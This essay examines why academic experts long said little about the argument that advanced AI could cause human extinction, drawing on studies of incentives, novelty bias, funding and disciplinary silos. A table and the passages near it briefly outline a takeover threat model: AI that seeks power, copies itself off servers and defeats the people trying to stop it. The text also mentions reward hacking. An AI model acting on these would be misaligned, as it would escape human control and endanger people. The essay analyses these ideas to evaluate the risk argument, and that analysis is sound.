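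An academic who wanted to work on the catastrophe argument in 2010 was in much the same position as the lone model-builder, with few colleagues to collaborate with or cite and few referees who knew the subject. They would also have had to write across several fields, which carries its own penalties. Donors who later paid for whole research centres moved a group of people at once, as Kitcher's laboratory directors do.

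The argument is also harder to check than the molecule. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when somebody produces it. Chemists can check a proposed structure and then award the prize. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way, and if it came true, nobody would be left to award a prize. A researcher who develops the argument has to persuade colleagues that it is good, and they may disagree about that for decades. The priority rule gives researchers much weaker encouragement when nobody can tell who has succeeded.

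In his later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens repeats that, if all goes well, researchers will explore fruitful new ideas and ignore unpromising ones. He then investigates how the priority rule might fail to get scientists to work on the right things. Experts could therefore ignore an idea whether the system is working or failing, and an outsider who sees that they have ignored one still has to find out which was the case.

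### In defence of deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes a case for trusting experts that doesn't rely on any particular theory of incentives. Lewis argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than an equally competent person's. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence. Adam is 80 per cent confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent confident. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60 per cent, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. He thinks an amateur who disagrees with an expert should move nearly all the way to the expert's view.

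Lewis applies this to people who believe they have found an argument that the experts have missed. He says most of them are mistaken. The argument may be irrelevant or already in the literature, or the experts may know about it "but don't bother to discuss it because it is so weak". People also tend to overrate arguments they are fond of.

Lewis's recommendation, though, differs from the inference from silence. He thinks that people should forecast what experts would believe after reading the argument, and that the natural test is to publish it and see whether experts change their minds. If reading it hardly affects their views, its proponents should think less of it. But if experts have never read the argument, their silence doesn't show that it failed to persuade them. Applying Lewis's test to the catastrophe argument therefore requires the opinions of people who have examined it, and a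 count of publications is a poor substitute.

He harshly criticises people who explain away expert opinion by pointing to bad incentives, and asks them, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts professional economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals at least know more. Incentives also rarely push people directly away from the truth. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, which is easier to get if the product does work. He adds that most cranks have a story about why the mainstream fails to recognise them.

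Bad academic incentives make experts' silence more likely whether or not an argument is sound, so they bring the likelihood ratio of silence closer to 1. They can raise it above 1 only if they make silence more likely for sound arguments than for unsound ones. Criticising academia is therefore a limited defence of the catastrophe argument. Someone who started with a credence of 10 per cent and becomes convinced that academic incentives are terrible should end up with a credence near 10 per cent, and would need a reason to believe the argument to go higher.

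Lewis accepts that expertise sometimes has gaps. Public health specialists know a great deal about the effects of smoking but much less about those of nicotine, so an amateur might catch up with them on nicotine fairly quickly. It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said they were. Lewis thinks that even in such cases outsiders can often do better by working out which experts to trust than by studying the physics. They might ask, for example, whether the explosives specialists changed their minds after talking to the physicists.

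### What researchers compete for

The comparison with markets has a more basic weakness. Economists argue that competition gives buyers what they are willing to pay for, which may not be truth. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) examined the claim that people will come to hold more true beliefs if only market forces regulate speech. They concluded that it fails because of what perfectly competitive markets maximise and because real markets are imperfect. One difficulty peculiar to information is that, while a person who buys a bad toaster soon finds out, a person who receives a message may never be able to tell whether it was true.

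*The Worst Test of Truth*, a law review article on the same metaphor, points out that legislators already assume, in securities regulation and mail fraud law, that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth. The state therefore polices information more strictly in commerce than elsewhere.

Goldman and Cox also mention an economic result that closely resembles the inference from silence. If sellers can show that their product is good, buyers will assume the worst about any seller who shows nothing. Sellers of good products therefore reveal what they know, then sellers of fairly good ones do, and eventually only the worst keep quiet. Cowen's reasoning about the missing model has the same form, since people who believed in a high risk and could model it would have strong reason to publish the model. But Goldman and Cox note that the result holds only if buyers can verify what sellers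 disclose and lying is penalised, and they doubt how often these conditions are met. Readers could not check the assumptions behind a model of AI catastrophe, so publishing one would prove much less than a seller proves by letting a buyer inspect a car's engine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the catastrophe argument's best-known proponent, wrote a short book in 2017 about when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts. His argument depends on separating the question of whether anyone could profit by doing better than the current system from the question of whether the system produces good results. His example is an overpriced housing market. Sensible investors may know that prices will fall, but they can't easily profit from this because they have no way to bet against an individual house, so optimistic buyers keep the price too high.

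Yudkowsky describes academic research in the same terms. In his hypothetical example, researchers choose projects to win citations, grantmakers choose projects to win prestige, and both groups compete as hard as they can. Every project that promises plenty of citations and prestige gets done. A project that would save many lives but bring neither stays undone, even if everyone can see how valuable it is, because an altruistic researcher cannot find a funder and an altruistic funder cannot find a qualified researcher.

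He sorts the causes of such failures into three kinds:

- **The people who decide do not benefit.** A large study that settled whether a treatment works would help patients. But science gives most of the credit to the original discoverer, so the researchers who would have to run the study, and the funders who would have to pay for it, have little reason to bother.
- **The people who decide cannot get the information they need.** A buyer who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones distrusts every seller. A professor who receives long, unusual arguments from strangers has the same trouble, because the authors of bad ones are just as insistent that theirs are important. Each professor may also wait for a colleague to read one first.
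- **Everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave alone.** Hiring committees look for papers in prestigious journals because the strongest candidates publish there, and the strongest candidates publish there because hiring committees look. A committee that ignored prestige would get weaker candidates, and a young researcher who ignored it would not get a job.

Kitcher's hundred crystallographers are stuck in the same way as the hiring committees. Applied to the catastrophe argument, Yudkowsky's analysis undermines the step from "this would have been a great opportunity" to "somebody would have taken it". That step holds only if the opportunity offers the rewards researchers compete for, and an argument can matter enormously to the world but still be a bad subject for a doctoral thesis.

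Yudkowsky has an obvious interest in explaining why academics ignored him, and Lewis's question about being better than the experts applies fully to him. He acknowledges the danger, writing that with a little less self-doubt, one can invent such a story about any field, and that a person who finds broken institutions everywhere can no longer tell which ones are broken. He gives a modest example of using the method. His wife's winter depression did not respond to the standard light box, so he searched for studies of much brighter light. He found none, decided that their absence was little evidence about whether the idea would work, and put up more than a hundred bulbs in their home. By his account, this mostly cured her. The experiment cost little and produced a result within one winter, which is a large advantage over reasoning about incentives alone.

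In an admiring review, *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the book's central distinction with examples. A blogger who says that the Bank of Japan has the wrong policy could well be right, because insiders who agreed would find it hard to act. A blogger who says that IBM shares are mispriced, or that a famous open problem in computer science is easy, is probably wrong, because anyone who knew such a thing could benefit from it.

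Aaronson thinks Yudkowsky overlooks a simpler cause of failure. In his own fights with bureaucracies, Aaronson found that about two thirds of the time one person could have solved the problem without giving anything up and chose not to. He also thinks the last third of the book is weaker, because Yudkowsky recounts giving people advice but leaves out the details a reader would need to judge it.

Aaronson then asks whether his own field, theoretical computer science, is broken. It has a supply of well-defined problems, and anyone who solves one gets the credit, even an outsider. The barriers to entry are very low. Yet outsiders invented both Bitcoin and quantum computing, though theorists had laid some of the foundations. He wonders whether the field overvalues technical brilliance relative to simple, revolutionary ideas. Some of its members founded a conference to correct this, but over time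 it came to look much like the others.

So even in a field where the priority rule should work about as well as anywhere, researchers are better at solving recognised problems than at noticing new ones. In 2010 the catastrophe argument was not a recognised problem in AI research, and it had no agreed statement, test for a solution, or prize.

### How unusual papers fare

Economists and sociologists have tested parts of this theory on large collections of papers, and some of the evidence supports the marketplace premise. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. They estimated in advance how important each structure was likely to be. The more promising structures attracted more competing teams, as expected under the priority rule, and those teams finished faster but did lower-quality work.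 According to a policy brief on this research from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, the race for a scoop may threaten scientific progress. However, everyone in the field could see which proteins were worth pursuing, and the database assigns each structure an objective measure of quality. Researchers deciding whether to spend a year on AI risk had no such guidance.

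Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked at work whose value is harder to see. They checked whether each 2001 research article in the Web of Science, a large index covering all disciplines, cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They treated such a pairing as a sign that the article combined ideas in a new way, and gave more weight to pairings of journals that were far apart. Only about 11 per cent of the articles contained any new pairing.

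The most novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top 1 per cent by citations over their first three years, but more likely to be over fifteen years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, whose papers receive fewer citations on average. Committees usually decide on hiring and promotion within a few years of publication, so a researcher who writes a novel paper takes a risk and may see the reward too late.

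In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) asked whether the rewards of innovative research justify its risks. They used the abstracts of millions of papers in biomedicine and chemistry to build a network of the chemicals that researchers had studied together. They classed a paper as riskier if it linked two chemicals for the first time than if it returned to a known link. More than 60 per cent of the papers made no new connection. Journals and readers ignored risky work more often, but when it succeeded it earned more citations. On average it did somewhat better than conservative work, though not by enough to compensate for the greater chance of failure. After examining the winners of 137 scientific prizes, they concluded that researchers who take such risks are probably gambling on an occasional extraordinary success.

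These studies cover only published papers, so they cannot show whether journals reject novel work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) used records of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two leading biology journals and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. Like Wang and colleagues, they measured novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals. The most novel fifth of the manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. This is good evidence against the common complaint that referees and editors dislike anything new.

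But they also measured how conventional each manuscript's typical combination of references was, and the most conventional fifth had a 16.3-point advantage. A paper can score highly on both measures if it adds one surprising element to a familiar body of work. Editors were favouring new ideas that fitted into an existing literature, and in 2010 the catastrophe argument had little academic literature to fit into. The records also leave out papers that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection.

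Eminent researchers can discourage newcomers too. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields in the life sciences after the early deaths of 452 leading scientists. The scientists' former collaborators published less in those fields. People who had never worked with them published about 8 per cent more, and this new work was unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge these scientists while they were alive.

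None of these studies measured whether a paper's argument was sound, and a novel paper can easily be wrong. They do show that good, unusual work often goes unrecognized for years and that researchers have reason to avoid it, so a few years of neglect by experts is very weak evidence against an argument. These findings explain twenty years of neglect less well, because the best novel papers in the 2001 data had overtaken the conventional ones within fifteen years.

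### The cost of speaking

A researcher may find an argument convincing and still say nothing in public. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. He developed the idea partly to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

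Kuran's model assumes that people will speak once enough others have done so, and that the threshold varies from person to person. In a society of ten people, the thresholds might be 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. Only the person with a threshold of 0 speaks, because 10 per cent is too few for anyone else. If one of the thresholds of 20 fell to 10, that person would speak too, bringing the total to 20 per cent. That would be enough for the next person to speak, and so on until nine of the ten were speaking. A tiny change in one person's private feelings can therefore lead almost everyone to speak, and an observer who saw only the earlier silence could not have told the two societies apart.

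AI researchers who worried about catastrophe in the early 2010s had reason to keep quiet. GiveWell wrote at the time that many people laughed off the subject. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A junior researcher who heard this from someone who might review their grant application could easily decide not to mention their own worries.

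The spring of 2023 looks at least partly like one of Kuran's cascades. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Within a month, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and Hinton said recent progress had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Some signatories were probably revealing an old worry and others reporting a new one. Kuran's theory doesn't help us tell them apart, because it concerns opinions that people were hiding. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the researchers who were silent in 2012 secretly agreed with the argument.

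Some of the pressure at the companies that build the most advanced systems has come from contracts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, though he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released former employees from the promise. That summer Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them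 against people who raised safety concerns.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said they had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

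Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Colleagues who are wondering whether to raise a concern will have noticed that three people lost their jobs. If they don't know whether the reason was mishandling confidential information, as OpenAI says, or raising safety concerns, as the researchers say, they may keep quiet about safety as well as confidential information.

These cases explain less about the catastrophe argument than they might seem to. The promises prevented people from criticising a company, but they could still write about the dangers of advanced AI without mentioning it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement, so their employees could endorse the general argument without contradicting them. An employee takes a greater risk by saying that their own company is making a catastrophe more likely. The contracts and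 dismissals also did not affect university professors with permanent posts, who were free to write about the argument in the 2000s and 2010s but mostly did not.

### Rewards for alarm

Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have also had reasons to take up the argument, whatever they think of it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given hundreds of millions of dollars for work on risks from advanced AI, including about $5.5 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Companies have hired safety teams, and the British government has set up an institute to test advanced models. Newspapers now give front-page coverage to computer scientists' views on extinction, which they would once have ignored.

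Critics say this has distorted the debate. Ng told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction because it could lead to regulation that would hold back their competitors. If so, the companies' endorsement of the argument is poor evidence for it. The motive is plausible for some executives, but less so for Hinton, who gave up a senior job at one of those companies, or for academics who were already successful in other areas and did not need the grants.

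The money available for work on AI risk is also small compared with what companies pay people to make AI systems more capable, so a talented graduate who only wanted money would build models. But a fellowship in AI safety may be the best offer available to a philosopher or policy researcher with fewer alternatives, so the incentive to express concern is probably strongest outside the technical core of the field.

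Rewards of this kind affect the value of speech and silence differently. In the inattentive field described earlier, a sound argument would meet with silence 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the starting credence is 30 per cent and, for simplicity, that anyone who takes up the argument endorses it. Suppose also that donors offer rewards that turn some of the silences into endorsements.

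| Effect of the rewards | Credence after silence | Credence after endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rewards | 28 per cent | 68 per cent |
| They end half of all silences, whatever the argument's quality | 28 per cent | 32 per cent |
| They end 60 per cent of silences about a sound argument and 40 per cent about an unsound one | 21 per cent | 40 per cent |

If donors pay for concern whether or not the argument is sound, an endorsement becomes nearly worthless as evidence. The strength of silence as evidence doesn't change, because the rewards have made silence rarer by the same proportion for good and bad arguments. If donors can partly tell good arguments from bad, silence becomes stronger evidence against the argument, because a sound one would have been more likely to find support.

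AI risk is probably closer to the last row than to the middle one. Donors ask for research proposals, and some employ specialists to judge the work. An expert's silence in 2026 should therefore count somewhat more against the argument than the same expert's silence in 2010, when hardly anyone would have paid for an endorsement. The growth in favourable publications since then should also impress a newcomer less than it would if the authors had risked their careers.

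Sceptics can win attention as well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have built a large readership by arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do and misunderstand its risks. Editors and conference organisers who want a debate invite people with firm opinions on either side. A researcher who has read the catastrophe argument and thinks one premise is doubtful and the rest are fairly good has less to offer them, and still has a reason to stay silent.

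## Questions that fall between disciplines

A researcher who doubts one premise of the catastrophe argument and accepts the rest is usually an expert on only one or two of the premises. Dung's version, for example, depends both on what future AI systems will be able to do and on how companies and governments will behave. No university department teaches both subjects. Experts in each discipline may therefore leave the argument to the others, and if they all do, no one will respond to it, however good it is.

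### Six claims, five disciplines

Divided according to who is competent to judge each part, the argument makes about six claims:

| Claim | Discipline best placed to judge it | What its members usually study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems able to overpower humanity are possible this century | Machine learning | How to improve present systems |
| Companies or governments will build them despite the danger | Economics | Competition and investment in existing markets |
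| Training will not reliably give them the goals their designers intend | Machine learning | Errors that show up in tests |
| Power is useful for almost any goal | Decision theory | What an agent with given preferences should choose |
| AI systems will have goals in the sense this requires | Philosophy | What it is for a person or an animal to want something |
| Such systems could defeat the people trying to stop them | Computer security | Attacks by human beings |

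Other people would assign the claims to different disciplines. Political scientists, for example, know at least as much as economists about arms races. But machine-learning researchers, whom people usually have in mind when they talk about the experts' silence, are specialists on only two of the six claims and well-informed amateurs on the other four.

A specialist in one discipline can refute the argument by showing that a single claim is false, but endorsing it takes expertise from all five disciplines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives each of the six claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the claims above it are true. The chance that all six are true is then about 26 per cent. A security specialist who became certain of the last claim would raise this only to about 33 per cent, but one who showed that the last claim was false would reduce it to zero.

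If an argument had an obvious flaw within one field, a specialist in that field could point it out without learning anything about the others. But some flaws lie between fields. In decision theory, a goal is a ranking of outcomes. In machine learning, it is often a quantity that training pushes a system to increase, and in the philosophy of mind it is something like a desire. An argument could use "goal" correctly in each sense and satisfy a specialist in each field, but still fail because nothing connects the three meanings, a mistake that no specialist is responsible for finding.

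Specialists also have little professional reason to judge the whole argument. Someone who works out how an AI system could copy itself off a company's servers has a paper for a security conference. Adding a view on economic competition and the nature of desire would not help it get past the referees, who know no more about those subjects than the author does. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when biomedical researchers became more specialised by one standard deviation, the citation impact of their work was 25.7 per cent higher. The benefit is smaller for experienced researchers. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists change topic less often than others during the first twelve years or so of their careers, and more often after that. Established professors were therefore the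 most likely to take up a question of this kind, but there are fewer of them than of junior researchers.

A discipline can also take up parts of an argument without the whole. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and later acquired a technical programme from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It listed five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, including systems that earn rewards in unintended ways and systems that fail when conditions change. A researcher can work on either problem without having an opinion about human extinction. Such publications bear on the third claim in the table, but a newcomer who counted them as endorsements of the catastrophe argument would include many people who have never considered it.

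### The cost of crossing over

An academic who did want to judge the whole argument would need money, sympathetic reviewers and probably a change of subject.

In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined all 18,476 proposals, funded or not, that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received from 2010 to 2014. Applicants choose from a list of 1,238 research fields and say what percentage of the project belongs to each. They converted these percentages into an interdisciplinarity score from 0 to 1, using a formula from biodiversity research. A proposal scores highly if it is evenly divided among fields that are far apart, so a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

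Proposals with higher interdisciplinarity scores were less likely to win a grant. The fitted regression line puts the chance at 20.5 per cent for a proposal in a single field and 14.7 per cent for one with the highest possible score. The pattern held in nearly all fields, and neither the number of investigators nor the type of university explained it.

The Australian data include no independent measure of the proposals' quality, and Bromham and colleagues accept that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in average quality. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer suggests that the reviewers may be at fault, because people trained in one discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project will combine its parts. Judging how the parts fit together is also the main difficulty in assessing the catastrophe argument.

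Even if the whole penalty is unfair, it is too small to explain experts' silence. Suppose ten groups had each submitted a proposal on the catastrophe argument with the highest possible score, and their chances were independent. The probability that at least one would get a grant is about 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for ten single-field proposals. A penalty of that size would reduce the number of papers on the argument, but some would still be written. If funding bodies kept academics away from the argument, they must have done so mainly by discouraging them from applying, and the data don't include proposals that were never written.

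Reviewing is easier to study fairly, since many people can score the same proposal. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a competition for research ideas about hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They divided 150 short proposals at random among 142 researchers, who each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues then measured how close each reviewer's publications were to the subject of each proposal. Because they compared different reviewers of the same proposal, differences in quality between proposals cannot explain what they found.

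Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to work close to their own, with a gap of about 0.9 points between the closest and the most distant reviewers. They think experts notice more faults. People who complain that narrow specialists mistreat interdisciplinary work might have expected outsiders to give the lower scores.

If experts also judge arguments more harshly when they fall within their own field, then each premise of the catastrophe argument will look weakest to the people who know most about it. The philosopher will object to the account of goals and accept the claims about machine learning, while the machine-learning researcher will do the opposite. Both could happen even if the argument were sound. But the specialists' objections may also be correct. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they could not tell whether the harsher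 scores were more accurate.

They also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of the proposals scored badly. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The analysis used 689 of the scores and adjusted for the author's record and the features of the proposal, but Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel projects really are worse bets. Still, the result fits the journal records described earlier, in which editors liked new ideas best when the rest of the paper was conventional.

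Papers tend to be cited less when researchers change subject, an effect that Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and colleagues called the "pivot penalty" in a 2025 paper in Nature. They measured how far each of about 26 million papers moved from its authors' recent work by comparing the journals cited in each. Of the 2020 papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier research, 7.4 per cent were in the most-cited 5 per cent of their field, compared with 2.2 per cent of those that moved furthest away. The penalty has grown over five decades and applied even to researchers who switched to COVID-19 during the pandemic, when governments and the public badly wanted results.

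The pivot penalty is hard to interpret because citations measure attention. Researchers may ignore a newcomer's paper because they don't know the author, even if the paper is good, or because the author hasn't learned the field and the paper is naive. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but suggested other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

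*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) offers some support for both readings. Doctoral programmes were less likely to accept applicants who wanted to change discipline, well before those applicants had a reputation to lose. A letter of recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, so connections mattered a lot. But the students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the programmes' caution had some basis. In 2010, a student who wanted to write a thesis on the catastrophe argument would have had trouble finding anyone to write such a letter, since hardly any professors worked on it.

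### Dung beetles and human extinction

Nick Bostrom made the best-known comparison showing how little academics had written about these questions. A bar chart in his 2013 article gave the number of papers on four topics in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, as of August 2012. There were fewer papers on "human extinction" than on "dung beetle", "Star Trek" or "zinc oxalate", a chemical compound. Bostrom found this striking because he considered the other topics less important.

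Bostrom apparently counted the papers that Scopus returned for each phrase, since the labels on the chart are in quotation marks. This makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because it is hard to write about dung beetles without naming them, while a paper on nuclear winter, engineered pandemics or the control of AI systems need never contain the words "human extinction". Bostrom said in a note that much academic work bears on particular risks of this kind. Such counts also reflect how easy a subject is to study, and a biologist can collect data on dung beetles in a single summer.

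The chart is decent evidence that very few academics in 2012 had made human extinction as such their subject, but it doesn't show what the others thought of any argument. Bostrom attributed the neglect partly to the multidisciplinary nature of the problem and partly to standard research methods not suiting the biggest risks. He also warned that if funding increased, too much of it might go to smaller risks that an established discipline could study with its usual methods.

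The count is now out of date. *Democratising Risk* describes the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) as a relatively small field that has grown considerably in about ten years, with hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists.

### Separate literatures

In the past two years, several groups have studied who works with whom and who cites whom in AI research. The closest neighbour of AI safety is AI ethics, which is mostly about harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions that nobody can appeal against. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same field. They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were linked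 by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had nothing to do with who worked together.

This gap is real but modest. About half of the authors with at least two papers in the sample had used the vocabulary of both fields. Co-authorship also shows only who works together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, and people can learn from a paper without meeting its author. The size of the sample may be more telling, since only about 3 per cent of the papers they started with dealt with safety at all, even under a definition that covered much more than catastrophe.

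Even research communities with a lot in common tend to cite their own work. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that researchers in machine learning, computer vision and language processing cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes a similar split between research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and are commonly used to get the model to behave as its designers intend. Evaluation metrics also score answers, but to measure their quality. Papers on reward models mostly cite one another, and their other citations tend to be to work from machine-learning conferences. If people who build such similar tools rarely cite each other, it is no surprise that machine-learning researchers rarely cite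 philosophers on human extinction, and this is very weak evidence of what they think of the philosophers' argument.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closest to measuring how often one field is silent about another. They collected 1,775 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they searched laboratories' websites as well as journals. A language model then rated how far each paper engaged with the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. Only 1.48 per cent of the ethics papers, or about 26, rejected the safety researchers' framing of the problem outright, roughly one for every fifty that did not mention safety. Some of those rejecting it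 argued that fears of losing control presume abilities that real systems often lack.

The ratings are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and more after reading its reasons. They also define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other side, which their method can't detect. Researchers writing about bias in facial recognition have no particular reason to bring up the loss of control over future systems. Some of them may have considered the catastrophe argument and thought it worthless, but a reader couldn't tell that from their papers.

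### Telling neglect from rejection

Other subjects have crossed disciplinary boundaries and still won attention. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a steam engineer, argued that burning fossil fuels was warming the Earth. Fifty years later, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which physicists, biologists and economists assess the evidence together. Nuclear winter drew attention much faster. In December 1983 five scientists, including Carl Sagan, argued in the journal Science that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet after a nuclear war. Their argument combined military planning, the behaviour of fires and atmospheric physics, and it concerned a catastrophe that nobody could test. By 1986 other researchers had run their own models and were arguing that the cooling would be milder. Cowen could not find this sort of response, with models and rival models, for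 AI.

Defenders of the catastrophe argument can reply that nuclear winter fell within an existing field. Its proponents knew how to model dust in the atmosphere, and other atmospheric scientists could check their work without leaving their own field. Climate researchers could measure carbon dioxide, but in 2010 nobody could measure how likely a superhuman AI system was to seize power. I think this explains why experts didn't take up the argument, but it also helps the sceptics' case, because an argument is harder to support, as well as harder to publish, when there is nothing to measure.

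A sceptic can also say that experts in each discipline passed over the argument because the part they understood was weak. But an argument with weak parts does not always fail. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued for continental drift from fossils, rock formations and traces of ancient climates. Specialists could find fault with each line of evidence, but together the lines pointed in the right direction. The six claims in the table, by contrast, all have to be true. If each independently had a 60 per cent probability, the chance that all six are true would be under 5 per cent. If the case for AI risk instead rests on many separate lines of evidence, as Bensinger describes, it is more like Wegener's, but a critic then needs to know which lines are supposed to be independent.

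When experts reject a claim, they usually leave a record. In March 1989, two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the result, and many published their failures. By November, a panel advising the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unpersuasive. Most physicists have ignored cold fusion since then, and their silence is informative because anyone can look up the tests and review that preceded it. No comparable episode preceded the academic silence about AI catastrophe in 2010.

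If there is no record of specialists examining an argument, one can ask them which premise fails. Specialists who have examined the argument and rejected it should be able to state it accurately and name the step they reject, and those in the same field should often name the same step. If they describe a different argument, or object only to premises outside their field, they have probably not examined it closely.

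If academics neglected the argument because it had no funding, colleagues or journals, some of them should take it up once these exist, whereas if they rejected it, new money should mostly attract people who need the money. Research on AI risk has grown a great deal since the mid-2010s, which fits neglect better, but donors paid for much of that growth. The judgments of specialists with secure positions in other areas are better evidence, particularly specialists who first read the argument carefully after it became respectable and had nothing to gain from accepting or rejecting it.

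## The time cost of evaluating an argument

Even a specialist with a secure position and nothing to gain from the verdict needs time to evaluate an argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* runs to several hundred pages, and a reader from another part of AI would also have to learn its vocabulary and look up the objections. Most researchers already have more papers in their own field than they can read. They may therefore leave the argument about AI catastrophe unread for lack of time, regardless of its quality.

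### Deciding whether to read

A researcher who wants to spend time well should read an argument if

p × V > c

Here p is the researcher's estimate, before reading, of the chance that the argument is sound. V is the value to the researcher of finding out that it is sound, and c is the time it takes to read it. Both can be measured in hours of work, with V being the number of hours the researcher would give up to make the discovery.

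Suppose a researcher thinks an argument has a 1 per cent chance of being sound, would spend up to 300 hours to learn that it was, and would need 10 hours to evaluate it. The expected gain is worth 3 hours, less than the 10 needed, so the researcher leaves it unread. Evaluating it would be worth the time only if the chance were above 10/300, or about 3.3 per cent. Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman use the same rule in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* for shoppers deciding whether to look into an unfamiliar product.

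Now a trusted colleague recommends the argument, and the researcher's estimate rises to 5 per cent. The expected gain is 15 hours, so the researcher reads it. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation has this effect if the colleague is about five times as likely to recommend a sound argument as an unsound one. Researchers can therefore read one argument and ignore another that is equally good, because only one author knows somebody they trust. In 2010 the people recommending the catastrophe argument mostly worked outside universities, and few AI researchers knew them.

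The rule leaves out anything the researcher might gain from finding a flaw, which matters once an argument is famous. If a researcher is 99 per cent sure that the argument fails, and publishing a refutation would be worth 20 hours to them, the expected gain from reading is 3 hours from the chance that the argument is sound plus almost 20 from the chance that it isn't, which is a good reason to read it.

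### What screening does to the evidence

In screening, a researcher estimates p without reading the argument. What an outsider can learn from screening depends on whether that estimate is related to the argument's soundness.

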